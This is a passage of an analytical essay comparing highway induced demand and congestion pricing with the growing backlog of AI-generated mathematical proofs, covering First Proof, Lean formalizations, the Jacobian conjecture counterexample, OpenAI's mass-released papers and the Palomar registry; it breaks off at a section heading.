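Between 1950 and 1990, the population of America's central cities fell by 17 percent within their 1950 boundaries, while their metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72 percent. Highways are a plausible cause, since a faster commute lets people live farther out. But governments may also have built highways to places where people were already moving, so a simple comparison of cities can't show how much of the change highways caused.

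Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, got around this with a 1947 federal highway plan, which was meant to connect distant cities and serve national defence, not to help people commute. Some metropolitan areas got more planned highways than others simply because they lay closer to other population centres. Baum-Snow used the number of planned highways in each of 139 areas as an instrumental variable, predicting from it how many highways would be built and then estimating how population changed with the predicted number.

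He counted "rays", highways that run from the city centre to the suburbs, so a highway passing through the centre counts as two. Each ray reduced the central city's population by about 9 percent, and each highway through the centre reduced it by about 18 percent. He calculates that the central cities would have grown by 8 percent without the interstate system, instead of shrinking.

*Highway Penetration of Central Cities* (Cox, Gordon and Redfearn, 2008) calls the 18 percent figure "remarkably large" and argues that highways were not a major cause of suburbanization. Baum-Snow's own estimates range from about 6 percent per ray in an ordinary regression to about 12 percent in his main specification, which uses the 1947 plan. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Even on his figures, highways explain only about a third of the central cities' decline relative to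 their metropolitan areas. Other researchers he cites point to crime, racial preferences and school desegregation.

People may have left city centres because highways made them worse places to live or because highways made the suburbs easier to reach, and population figures alone can't separate the two effects. In *Freeway Revolts!*, Brinkman and Lin (2022) tried to do so. In their model of Chicago, lower quality of life near freeways accounts for a third of the freeways' effect on the decline of the central city. Much of the harm comes from the freeway acting as a barrier, which is closer to Tao's point about once-walkable neighbourhoods.

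The interstates were among the most heavily planned roads in history, although Tao presents thoughtful planning as the remedy that came late. The committee whose recommendations shaped them considered population, industry, farming, military sites and traffic between regions. By 1947 the federal government had approved 37,324 miles of routes. The planners' goals did not include protecting the neighbourhoods the roads would cross. Tao's "AI planning" could likewise do harm, even if it is careful, if its goals are too narrow. For example, a programme designed to maximize the number of theorems proved could neglect the people who need to understand them.

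### Why new roads fill up

Tao lists traffic congestion among the drawbacks of building for cars, although relieving congestion is a common reason to build a road. A new road makes driving faster at first. People then make trips they had avoided, companies send more trucks, and some households move to the area. This extra traffic, called induced demand, increases delays until driving is about as slow as before.

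Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured it for interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their main equation amounts to

$$Q = cR^{\rho},$$

where $R$ is the total length of the lanes, $Q$ is the total distance people drive on them, and $c$ stands for everything else about the city, such as its population and climate. The exponent $\rho$ shows how strongly driving responds to road building. If $\rho$ is 0, new lanes bring no new traffic. If it is 1, driving rises in proportion to the lanes.

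Like Baum-Snow, they had to allow for the possibility that traffic causes road building as well as being caused by it. To do this, they used the 1947 plan, a map of railways from 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. All three influenced where interstates went, but the planners, railway builders and explorers are unlikely to have anticipated how much people would drive in the late twentieth century. Their preferred estimate of $\rho$ is 1.03, so 10 percent more interstate leads to about 10.3 percent more driving.

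Suppose a city has 1,000 kilometres of lanes, and people drive 10 million kilometres a day on them. An average stretch of lane then carries 10,000 vehicles a day. If the city adds 100 kilometres of lanes and driving also rises by 10 percent, people drive 11 million kilometres a day on 1,100 kilometres of lanes, and an average stretch still carries 10,000 vehicles a day. More people can travel, which has some value, but the roads are as crowded as before.

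Proportional growth is not inevitable. In *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter* (2021), Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal studied 545 European cities between 1985 and 2005, using the location of Roman roads to predict where governments would build highways. They also found induced demand, but it was much weaker where drivers paid tolls. The first column of figures below gives the estimates of $\rho$, and the other two are calculated from the formula.

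| Setting | Estimated $\rho$ | Extra driving from 10% more lanes | Change in traffic per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| US metropolitan areas (Duranton and Turner) | 1.03 | 10% | up 0.3% |
| European cities on average (Garcia-López and colleagues) | 1.2 | 12% | up 2% |
| European cities without tolls | 1.9 | 20% | up 9% |
| European cities with tolls on every highway | 0.3 | 3% | down 6% |

The European estimates are less precise than the table may suggest. The average of 1.2 is not statistically different from 1. Garcia-López and colleagues also urge caution about their findings on tolls, because governments may have put tolls on the busiest roads. Both studies measure how far people drive, not how fast, so they are only indirect evidence about delays.

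Most of the growth in American traffic also had causes other than road building. In the average metropolitan area Duranton and Turner studied, interstate lanes increased by about 12 percent between 1983 and 2003, while driving on them more than doubled. With $\rho$ close to 1, the new lanes can account for only about 13 percentage points of that increase. Induced demand explains why building roads fails to relieve congestion, but it doesn't explain most of the congestion.

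These findings concern longer roads, so they do not test Tao's claim that faster cars can make traffic worse. But they raise a difficulty for his proposal for machine-friendly infrastructure, which he models on roads for vehicles only, because new freeways seem to draw few cars off ordinary streets. Duranton and Turner estimate that 10 percent more interstate takes only about 0.5 percent of the traffic off other major urban roads. This diversion accounts for at most a tenth of the new traffic on the interstate.

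If mathematics worked the same way, libraries of machine-made proofs would fill mostly with proofs that nobody would otherwise have produced, and journals would receive nearly as many AI-written papers as before. This is an inference from road traffic, not a finding about mathematics. Extra work done outside the journals can also be harmless. The Equational Theories Project, for example, took up no referee's time. Problems would start when contributors wanted people to read, publish or reward their results.

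### Pedestrian streets and tolls

Cities have also tried to control where cars go and how many enter. In 1963 a team led by the planner Colin Buchanan published *Traffic in Towns*, a report for the British government that compared a town to a building with corridors and rooms. Main roads would be the corridors for through traffic. In the areas between them, the rooms, the number of cars allowed would depend on their effect on the quality of life. Tao's combination of machine routes and walkable areas has much the same design. Protecting the areas between main roads in Buchanan's version would have required a great deal of new road building and demolition.

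A pedestrian street is a simpler version of the same idea. Copenhagen closed its main shopping street, Strøget, to cars in 1962. Nobody has to calculate how much traffic such a street can bear, and anyone can see a car that shouldn't be there. AI use in mathematics is much harder to see.

Duranton and Turner found that neither more roads nor more buses reduced driving, and named congestion pricing as the main remaining remedy. In Europe, however, Garcia-López and colleagues found that expanding public transport did reduce congestion. *How can urban congestion be mitigated?* (2018) compares tolls with low-emission zones, which keep polluting vehicles out of city centres. Such zones are meant mainly to reduce pollution, whereas a toll discourages driving by making it more expensive. A rule against AI-written papers would resemble a low-emission zone because it would sort submissions by how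 they were written, without limiting the number that comply with it.

London began charging drivers to enter its centre in 2003, and the number of vehicles entering fell by nearly a fifth. Delays fell too, but later returned to about their old level, which Transport for London attributed largely to roadworks. Stockholm provides clearer evidence that charging itself reduces traffic. During a trial in the first half of 2006, traffic across the boundary of the charging zone fell by about a fifth. Most of that traffic returned when the trial ended, and traffic fell again after the charge became permanent in 2007.

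In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Most pay up to $9 (Lassen, 2026, *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*). The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the toll, reports in *Less Traffic, Better Transit* that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11 percent. Public transport ridership rose by 7 percent. The toll also raised about $550 million after costs, which the authority is using to back borrowing for new trains, signals and a subway extension.

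Speeds improved unevenly. Particle.news' *One Year In, NYC Congestion Pricing Cuts Traffic 11%* reports that travel times at key crossings into the zone improved by an average of 23 percent, but that buses inside it went only 2 to 3 percent faster. Taxi activity increased, which may have used up some of the space other drivers left. These are the operator's own figures, and a year-on-year comparison can't rule out other causes. Still, the fall in traffic fits what happened in London and Stockholm.

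The equivalent of a toll in mathematics would be a fee or a work requirement for submitting a paper. A fee would hardly deter an AI company, but it could exclude a mathematician at a poor university. A work requirement might be fairer. If every paper needs two referee reports, for example, a journal could require each author to write two reports on other papers. Reviewing capacity would then grow with submissions, much as New York's toll pays for trains. But this works only if the authors are competent to referee, and several people who sent AI-generated proofs to the Erdős site said they could not judge even their own.

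### Where mathematics differs from a city

According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, people replying to Tao's thread questioned how far the comparison could be taken and urged mathematicians to analyse AI formally and objectively instead of speculating about society. But speculation about society and formal analysis can go together. In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs suggested that traffic expands to fill new highways, and Duranton and Turner later turned his suggestion into an equation and estimated it. To do the same for mathematics, researchers would first have to decide what corresponds to road space.

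Expert attention is a better match for the narrow streets than journals and conferences, which are ways of directing that attention. A car takes up road that no other car can use at the same moment, and an expert who spends a week assessing one argument can't spend that week on another. Proofs and journal space aren't limited in this way, since many people can read the same proof at once and a journal can put any number of papers online. The limit on expert time fits Tao's view, which The Decoder reported alongside the thread, that the bottleneck has moved to evaluation because ideas have become easy to produce.

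With this repair, mathematics may be more prone to congestion than a city. Drivers who add to a jam also have to sit in it, which deters some of them from driving. In Duranton and Turner's model, this limits traffic because people stop adding trips when another is no longer worth making. But someone who submits an AI proof without reading it can do other things while a referee works on it. Delay matters more to a young mathematician who needs publications to get a job, but it may matter little to an amateur or a company.

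The backlog could therefore keep growing. Suppose referees can handle 100 papers a month and authors submit 120, so the backlog grows by 20 a month. If journals recruit 10 percent more referees, it grows by only 10 a month. But if the shorter wait encourages authors to submit 10 percent more papers, referees can handle only 110 of the 132 submitted each month, and the backlog grows by 22, faster than before the recruitment. Whether authors would respond this way is an open question, which journals could investigate by comparing submissions before and after they add editors or referees.

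The comparison also assumes that somebody wants to make the journey. A driver chooses the destination, so even the extra trips on a new freeway are worth something to the people who make them. An AI system may choose the question as well as find the answer. Abramov, for instance, asked Claude to pick an open problem, though he was at least curious about the result. More traffic on a road usually shows that people value the road, but more proofs in a library would not show that people value the proofs because, as Litt noted, a computer can produce endless theorems that nobody wants.

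Cities also have governments with legal powers, whereas mathematical institutions rely mainly on their control of recognition. The model ordinance of 1927–28 was only a template, much like the Leiden Declaration, but the cities that adopted it had police and courts to enforce it. Even legal powers can be contested, as when the Trump administration tried to end New York's toll and threatened to withhold federal transport money. A court order in May 2025 kept the toll in force while the case continued (MTA, *Governor Hochul Highlights Success of Congestion Pricing*), and in January 2026 the judge was preparing to hear further arguments (6sqft, *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*).

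Mathematicians have had much less time to respond than city governments had. In the metropolitan areas Baum-Snow studied, states had completed 22 percent of the eventual interstate mileage by 1960 and 92 percent by 1980, so residents could watch the early freeways for years before the last ones opened. In mathematics, an AI tool solved only 1 or 2 percent of the Erdős problems it tried in systematic tests early in 2026, and that October OpenAI released more than 700 research papers in one day. But policies are easier to undo than freeways, which can divide a neighbourhood for generations. A journal or website can change its policy in a day, so mathematicians can risk trying rules that turn out badly, provided they correct them before a generation of students has missed its training.

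The difference most favourable to mathematics is that AI can do some of the work it creates. A car can't widen the street it drives on, but software can save experts time by formalizing a proof and checking every step. How far this eases the congestion depends on whether experts lack time to check proofs or to understand them.

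## Whether the shortage is in checking proofs or in understanding them

Tao told Patel in March that the bottleneck in science generally had moved from finding ideas to evaluating them. Evaluating a scientific theory can take decades. According to the introduction to Patel's interview, a better theory may at first make worse predictions, as Copernicus's did while it still had the planets moving in circles. In mathematics, evaluation includes both checking a proof and understanding it, and people can establish that a proof is correct without understanding it. Tao made this distinction in a later thread on the change from proof scarcity to proof abundance. He described a growing "impedance mismatch" (an engineering term for components that pass a signal on badly) between generating, verifying and digesting proofs.

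Better proof assistants will solve most of the problem if the shortage is in checking proofs, but if it is in understanding them, these tools will mainly add to the backlog of correct proofs that nobody has understood.

### First Proof and its referees

Tao saw an early sign of the mismatch in the first round of First Proof. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research with encrypted answers, which they unlocked about a week later. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question had a human proof of roughly five pages or less, and that the best public AI systems struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt. Anyone could take part, and the organizers did not grade the results.

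People soon posted plausible solutions, far more than experts or automated tools could readily verify. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. One of its attempts, for example, first seemed likely to be correct but was reassessed after criticism from experts and others, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

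For the second round, the organizers arranged the checking themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with unpublished human proofs of at most eight pages. Several public models had solved none of them in preliminary tests. The organizers gave each of four AI systems 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. The other three were academic "harnesses", programs that call public models and manage their work.

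The systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty experts refereed them, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard, without knowing which system had written each one. Each solution got at least two reports and one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Either of the top two grades counted as a pass, and by that standard the systems solved seven of the ten problems. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

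The four runs cost about $9,100 in total, or roughly $230 per solution, ranging from $117 for ChatGPT to $4,799 for the harness from Tao's university. ChatGPT, at about $12 a problem, passed on four of the nine problems compared. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the harness of that name, built mainly at ETH Zurich, passed on six. If all 30 referees attended both days of the meeting, each solution also took about a day and a half of expert time, even though solutions were supposed to be at most 12 pages long. At that point, checking a proof was expensive compared with generating one.

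It was also uncertain. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for automatic graders built from these solutions. The test's designers left out one system, whose proofs were full of errors, and then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30.

A passing grade was weak evidence that a proof was easy to digest. The organizers had told referees to give at least "minor revisions" to any correct and comprehensible solution, however bad its exposition or citations. Several solutions to a geometry problem followed an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. They borrowed his phrasing, sometimes line by line, and even his labels, without citing him. The referees also found that AI solutions often treated routine steps in careful detail and hurried over the hardest ones, the opposite of what a reader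 needs.

The third round, whose results came out in October, took the effort of reading proofs into account in its scoring. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank or an admittedly partial answer scored zero for correctness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, of five systems, ProofCouncil got nine problems right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three got four, three and none. A system built on Claude Opus 5.5 left five problems blank. The problems and scoring were new, so the results can't safely be compared directly with June's, but a public harness could by then solve nearly all the problems set by ten research mathematicians or teams.

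### The Erdős backlog

The Erdős Problems site relies on volunteers rather than a paid team of referees. They kept up with the first wave of AI solutions, when the site marked nearly 50 more problems as solved. After the February lull, submissions returned with the release of GPT-5.5 and a much-publicized solution to problem 1196. Nearly twenty were soon waiting for assessment, a backlog Tao called unprecedented.

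This supports the March claim, since proofs were arriving faster than people assessed them. But assessing a proof on the site means deciding whether the argument is correct, whether it answers the question Erdős meant, and whether someone has already published it. The backlog therefore shows a shortage of willing experts, but not which of these jobs takes most of their time. Proof assistants offer a better test because they have made checking correctness much easier.

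### Formalization in hours

On 21 June Tao reported a sudden change in the number theory project that had needed the table of logarithms. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) summarizes his post. Volunteers who knew both Lean and number theory had been taking weeks to claim and finish each formalization task, but AI tools were now completing almost every task within hours. The AI proofs were repetitive, ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones, and often worked at the wrong level of generality, so reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck.

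How much a proof's quality matters depends on what the code is for. In his May slides, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) distinguishes three levels of quality. Canonical proofs, such as those in Mathlib, must be reusable and consistent in style. Publication-level proofs are still carefully written but serve particular applications. Prototype-level proofs are loosely organized and written with speed as the priority. His project works at the prototype level, so a long, clumsy proof is still useful there, though it would be a burden in Mathlib.

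*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a formalization in algebraic geometry, shows what can be wrong with code that Lean accepts. Lean users type "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the title means that filling these gaps is the easier part. In one case, Claude Code should have proved that two quantities $A$ and $B$ are equal. It proved only that $B$ is zero whenever $A$ is zero, which was enough for the theorem at hand but of little use elsewhere. It also gave new names to things the library already contained. An automated loop could fix some of the problems the expert found, but others needed a judgement about how people would use the code later.

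Mathlib's volunteers have to make such judgements for every contribution. They look at whether a lemma is general enough and whether a proof breaks into reusable parts. *ProofJudge* (2026) describes the heavy burden on them as valid proofs become easier to produce. *Lean Census* (2026), which compares AI-generated libraries with human ones, finds that the AI libraries have longer proofs and a larger share of their text in pieces used only once.

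Some of the messiness in AI-written formal proofs may have little to do with AI. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) finds that OpenAI's Lean proofs are longer than Mathlib's and leave more assumptions unused, but that Lean code written by people for research projects has the same faults. Mathlib is tidy because reviewers shorten and rewrite what goes into it. Messy formal proofs may be normal for anyone working quickly, which AI has made much easier.

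### Fermat, finite groups and Riemann

The June report concerned small tasks, but much larger formalizations followed. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In a first-person account quoted on the blog skybrian-links, the writer reports that the model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. The writer called the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", but found in it proofs of very hard theorems in global class field theory, a part of number theory that had seemed a fantasy to formalize a month earlier.

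In September, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's last theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) puts the proof at about 14 million lines and says it overtook, in essentials, Kevin Buzzard's project, which would have occupied a team of experts for most of a decade. It reports that Buzzard was "still not depressed", because the AI had taken a somewhat different route through the literature and his team still had work to do.

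The "de Bruijn factor" of a formal proof is its length divided by the length of the human proof (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). The published proof of Fermat's last theorem fills 130 pages across two papers, or 5,200 lines at 40 lines to a page, so a formal proof of 14 million lines would have a factor of about 2,700. This exaggerates the difference, because the formal proof had to include a great deal of earlier mathematics that the papers cite. But a person who wants to learn why the theorem is true will still start with the papers.

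The company Axiom Math went further in October with the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The errors show that checking was in short supply long before AI. Machines have now checked one of the largest proofs in mathematics, but they did not make it any easier for one person to understand.

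The gap between checking a proof and understanding it is widest for the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's community certified a 17-million-line proof the day after its release. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to get through it. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the release, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both. Reading the shorter version at the same speed would take less than three days, though nobody understands a proof at a line a second. Cutting the proof to less than half a percent of its length makes understanding it far more manageable, but doesn't make the theorem any more certain.

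Ordinary papers are becoming easier to check too. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turned 20 research papers on optimization into Lean projects, all of which compiled with no proofs missing. Its developers still had to repair discrepancies in the results. People must check that each formal statement means the same as the original, but this is a much smaller job than refereeing every line.

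### A counterexample that anyone can check

Checking can also be separate from understanding without fast formalization, because some results need almost no checking. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that move the points of a space by applying polynomials to their coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never flattens space, so two points very close together cannot land in the same place. The conjecture said that such a map must have a polynomial inverse, which would mean that no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are.

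On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which He attributes to Claude Fable. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) sets it out. With $u$ as shorthand for $1 + xy$, the map sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to a new point with these coordinates:

$$f_1 = u\left(u^2 z + y^2(3u + 1)\right),$$

$$f_2 = y + 3x\left(u^2 z + y^2(3u + 1)\right),$$

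$$f_3 = x\left(2 - 3xy - x^2 z\right).$$

The determinant works out as $-2$ everywhere. Yet three different points,

$$\left(0, 0, -\tfrac14\right), \quad \left(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2}\right), \quad \left(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2}\right),$$

all land on $\left(-\tfrac14, 0, 0\right)$. For the second point, for example, $f_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. Anyone who can do first-year calculus can check the rest in an afternoon, and no referee or proof assistant is needed. But the formulas give no hint of why they work, or of how anyone might have thought of them.

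Mathematicians quickly supplied the missing explanation, as Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. A. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples the next day. Three days after that, D. Speyer found a geometric reason for them, which is that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve in the plane. Gao turned this idea into a general construction that works in every dimension above two. The resulting maps are not just the original with extra coordinates added, and for any chosen number, some of them send at least that many points to a typical destination.

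In September Arno van den Essen, who had written a book on the conjecture in 2000, showed how one could have found the example by simple means. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he thanks colleagues for checking the paper and for help with computer algebra. By November *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) had proved facts about every possible counterexample. For example, some destinations always receive fewer points than a typical one, and these exceptions form a set exactly one dimension smaller than the whole space. The two-dimensional case was still open.

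Verification took hours at most, a first explanation took four days, and the theory was still growing four months later. Conditions for understanding the result were about as favourable as they could be, since the problem was famous, the answer fits on three lines, and many specialists dropped other work to study it, which they could not do for hundreds of results at once.

Tao's blog post of 21 July, *A digestion of the Jacobian Conjecture counterexample*, is the AI-generated explanation that Weinreich likened to relaying grandmasters' moves. If Weinreich is right, AI supplied part of the digestion as well as the proof, and human understanding may not be what limits progress. But the objection applies better to who gets credit than to whether people learned anything. A reader who can follow an explanation and build on it has learned something, whoever wrote it. It is unclear how much of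 the later work depended on Tao's post, since Gao credits the geometric explanation to Speyer.

### What the 722 papers contained

OpenAI's release of 6 October gave mathematicians far more results than the Jacobian conjecture had. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts address 372 of them, about 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases, and estimates the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI supplied prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, although AGMAI had asked for both.

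The release covers much of mathematics. It includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. It also includes a proof of a faster way to multiply large matrices and a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture on colouring networks.

Correctness was a manageable problem. About 300 of the manuscripts, or 42 percent, had their main result formalized in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge. The others depended on human checking, and mistakes soon appeared. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error spoiled an argument in one manuscript and that two more relied on the same construction. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which brought the number of manuscripts with known faults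 to 17, a little over 2 percent. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

First Proof's referees spent a day and a half of expert time on each proof. At that rate, checking all 722 papers by hand would take about 1,100 expert-days, even if none exceeded 12 pages. Some run to 200 pages, so the true figure would be far higher, but a large profession could manage the work, and formalization keeps reducing it. Understanding the papers is a much bigger job if, as Weinreich estimates, explaining one in full often takes a graduate course.

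It is harder to measure how much mathematicians have absorbed. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is the most systematic early attempt. Xie had an AI system read the papers on 38 of the 372 problems, chosen because they were well known, and list the new lemmas, constructions and methods in each paper. The survey also compares these with earlier work and finds recurring patterns, such as applying an established method in a new setting and rediscovering known ideas without citing them. It does not certify the proofs, but it helps readers find the parts that might be worth borrowing without having to reconstruct a 200-page argument.

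Some people have already reused AI-written work. Xie describes a manuscript that takes a lemma from a separate paper on circuits with three layers of logic gates and uses it to prove a similar limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have also re-proved the faster method for multiplying matrices. These cases show that mathematicians can reuse such work within weeks when a result is prominent or a single idea is easy to detach. But they cover a small part of the release, and the mathematicians quoted in The Verge expected to need years for all of it.

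### A queue with two stages

A small calculation shows why faster checking cannot shorten that wait by itself. Suppose ten proofs arrive each week and mathematicians have time to read and understand four, but only after someone has checked them. All ten are correct. The outcome after ten weeks depends on how many proofs can be checked in a week:

| Checked per week | Waiting for a check | Checked but unread | Total unread |
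|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 60 | 60 |

If checkers can handle only two proofs a week, readers run out of work, and faster checking helps. Once checkers handle more than four, the total stays at 60 however fast they get. In general, with $c$ proofs checked per week, the number unread after $t$ weeks is

$$(10 - \min(c, 4))\,t.$$

Tao's March claim and his later emphasis on digestion are therefore compatible. For AI-written proofs, mathematicians were probably close to the first row in the spring, when experts spent days on each proof and sometimes disagreed. By the autumn, they had moved towards the last row, at least where AI tools could formalize the work.

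The example leaves out a benefit of checking. If half of each week's ten proofs were wrong and a fast checker removed them before anyone read them, 50 correct proofs would reach the readers in ten weeks, and only 10 would still be waiting to be read. This benefit was large early in 2026, when many submissions were wrong, but it shrinks as the proofs improve.

It also assumes that every proof is worth reading. If the 60 unread proofs settle minor questions, leaving them in a library does little harm, and many human papers already go largely unread. Mathematicians could read only the best four each week, but they would first have to find them, and they can't tell from a certificate whether a proof contains a new idea. Guides like Xie's may be more useful for finding those proofs than another round of verification.

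### Whether AI can explain its own proofs

The other way to shorten the queue is to make reading faster. Readers in the example would need to read ten proofs a week instead of four, spending 40 percent as long on each. AI-written explanations might make this possible. First Proof's referees found ChatGPT's exposition of one solution perhaps slightly better than a typical human's. Another system's solution to the same problem was so pedantic that they had trouble following its train of thought. Quality varied greatly, but nothing in those results suggests that AI can't write clear mathematics.

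The proofs themselves may be a harder obstacle to understanding. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models proved propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. The researchers compared the earlier propositions each proof relied on with those cited in Thomas Heath's standard English edition. The AI proofs had a recognizable style, which persisted when the researchers changed the prompts and differed more from Euclid's on propositions with more complex proofs. The researchers suggest that this style may partly explain why mathematicians find AI proofs hard to interpret. If so, improving the prose would not be enough, and someone would have to rebuild the argument from more familiar results.

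In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh concludes that making proofs mechanical hid the human side of mathematics in the choice of definitions and questions, but never removed it. His example is David Hilbert, who put geometry on a strict axiomatic footing in 1899 and reportedly said that one should be able to replace points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer glasses. The logic would still hold, but nobody could learn geometry that way.

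His best example comes from software of the late twentieth century. A group is a set with an operation that behaves like adding whole numbers or combining rotations. Textbooks define groups with a few simple rules. William McCune used a theorem-proving program to show that one rule is enough:

$$x \cdot \left(y \cdot \left(\left((z \cdot z^{-1}) \cdot (u \cdot y)^{-1}\right) \cdot x\right)\right)^{-1} = u.$$

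The computer's proof has about thirty lines, yet even an expert struggles to see how one line leads to the next. Traditional proofs use steps small enough for a person to grasp at once, but machine-generated proofs don't have to. Dividing the proof into smaller steps makes each one clear but the whole too long to take in. People need concepts that let them skip most of the steps.

Venkatesh argues that such concepts fit human minds in particular. He compares his own approach to a competition problem with that of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system. The problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n + b$ and $b^n + a$ stops changing once $n$ is large. (The only answer is $a = b = 1$.) Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by a prime number, because arithmetic with those remainders still allows the division and logarithms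 he learned at school. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by $ab + 1$, which usually isn't prime, so division can fail. The two arguments are closely related, and a trained number theorist can move between them, but until someone made that connection, AlphaProof's choice looked like a lucky guess.

An AI system could make the connection in this example itself. If it knew which concepts its readers use, it could translate its argument into them, and Tao's post on the Jacobian conjecture suggests that this is already possible with a person guiding it. The translation is harder when a proof needs a concept that people don't yet have. Venkatesh recalls that he and his coauthors worked out much of a theory before they could define its central object. They had examples, ways of making new ones, and a list of properties that any example should have. Other mathematicians may need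 a similar collection, and time to work through it, to learn a machine's new concept.

Explanations could therefore let people understand more proofs a week, but the queue would still grow unless people understood proofs as fast as new ones arrived. If AI tools doubled the readers' pace from four proofs a week to eight and also doubled arrivals from ten to twenty, 120 proofs would be waiting after ten weeks instead of 60.

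## Whether registries, contests and machine-written libraries can serve both people and machines

Tao proposed two kinds of machine-friendly infrastructure, large problem sets with machine-checked answers and libraries of rough proofs for people to refine. By late 2026 mathematicians had built versions of both, along with a public registry of formal proofs. These projects are good at establishing that proofs are correct, but there is much less evidence that they lead people to improve and reuse what machines produce.

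### One submission to Palomar

The registry, Palomar, opened on 18 August 2026. Tao describes it as, very roughly, a preprint server for Lean proofs, and he explains the need for it in *Palomar*, on his blog What's new. Anyone can post Lean code online and announce that it proves a theorem, but readers who aren't Lean experts can't easily tell whether it does. They would have to confirm that Lean accepts the proof, that the code contains no cheats, and that the formal statement means the same as the informal claim. The Lean FRO and ICARM, an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, incubated the registry, and Tao sits on its scientific advisory board.

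For example, *How rigid is maximum cardinality search?* (2026), an entry from October, studies a method for ordering the points of a network and how much the order changes when someone adds or removes a connection. The registered version covers 41 theorems.

Palomar's template for authors puts theorem statements and proofs in separate files. The Challenge file contains the definitions and theorem statements, with a placeholder for each proof. Human readers audit this file, so Palomar limits it to 1,000 lines. The Solution file contains the proofs and can use as much other code as it needs. The author also fills in a form on where the result came from, who wrote the proof and how much of the work was automated. To submit the project, the author gives the 40-character code that identifies an exact snapshot of the repository, so later edits don't change the registered version.

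A program called Comparator then does the mechanical check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which uses Comparator to grade proofs by AI models, explains the procedure. Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submitted proof separately, in a sealed-off part of the computer. It accepts the proof only if the proof establishes exactly the trusted statement, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes a fresh check by Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks each logical step. Palomar also runs two other kernels, nanoda and con-ron, which do the same job with different code.

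No program can settle whether the statement in the Challenge file matches the theorem the author describes in words, so a submission also goes through a review. The public record for the October entry lists a neutral review outcome, no warnings, and a high trust level. The paper describes registration as a way to preserve and index the work, "not a review endorsement". *Greedy Uniformity on Trees* (2026), whose nine main theorems are also in the registry, adds that an entry does not show who proved a result first or whether a stronger theorem already exists.

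### How a Lean proof can mislead

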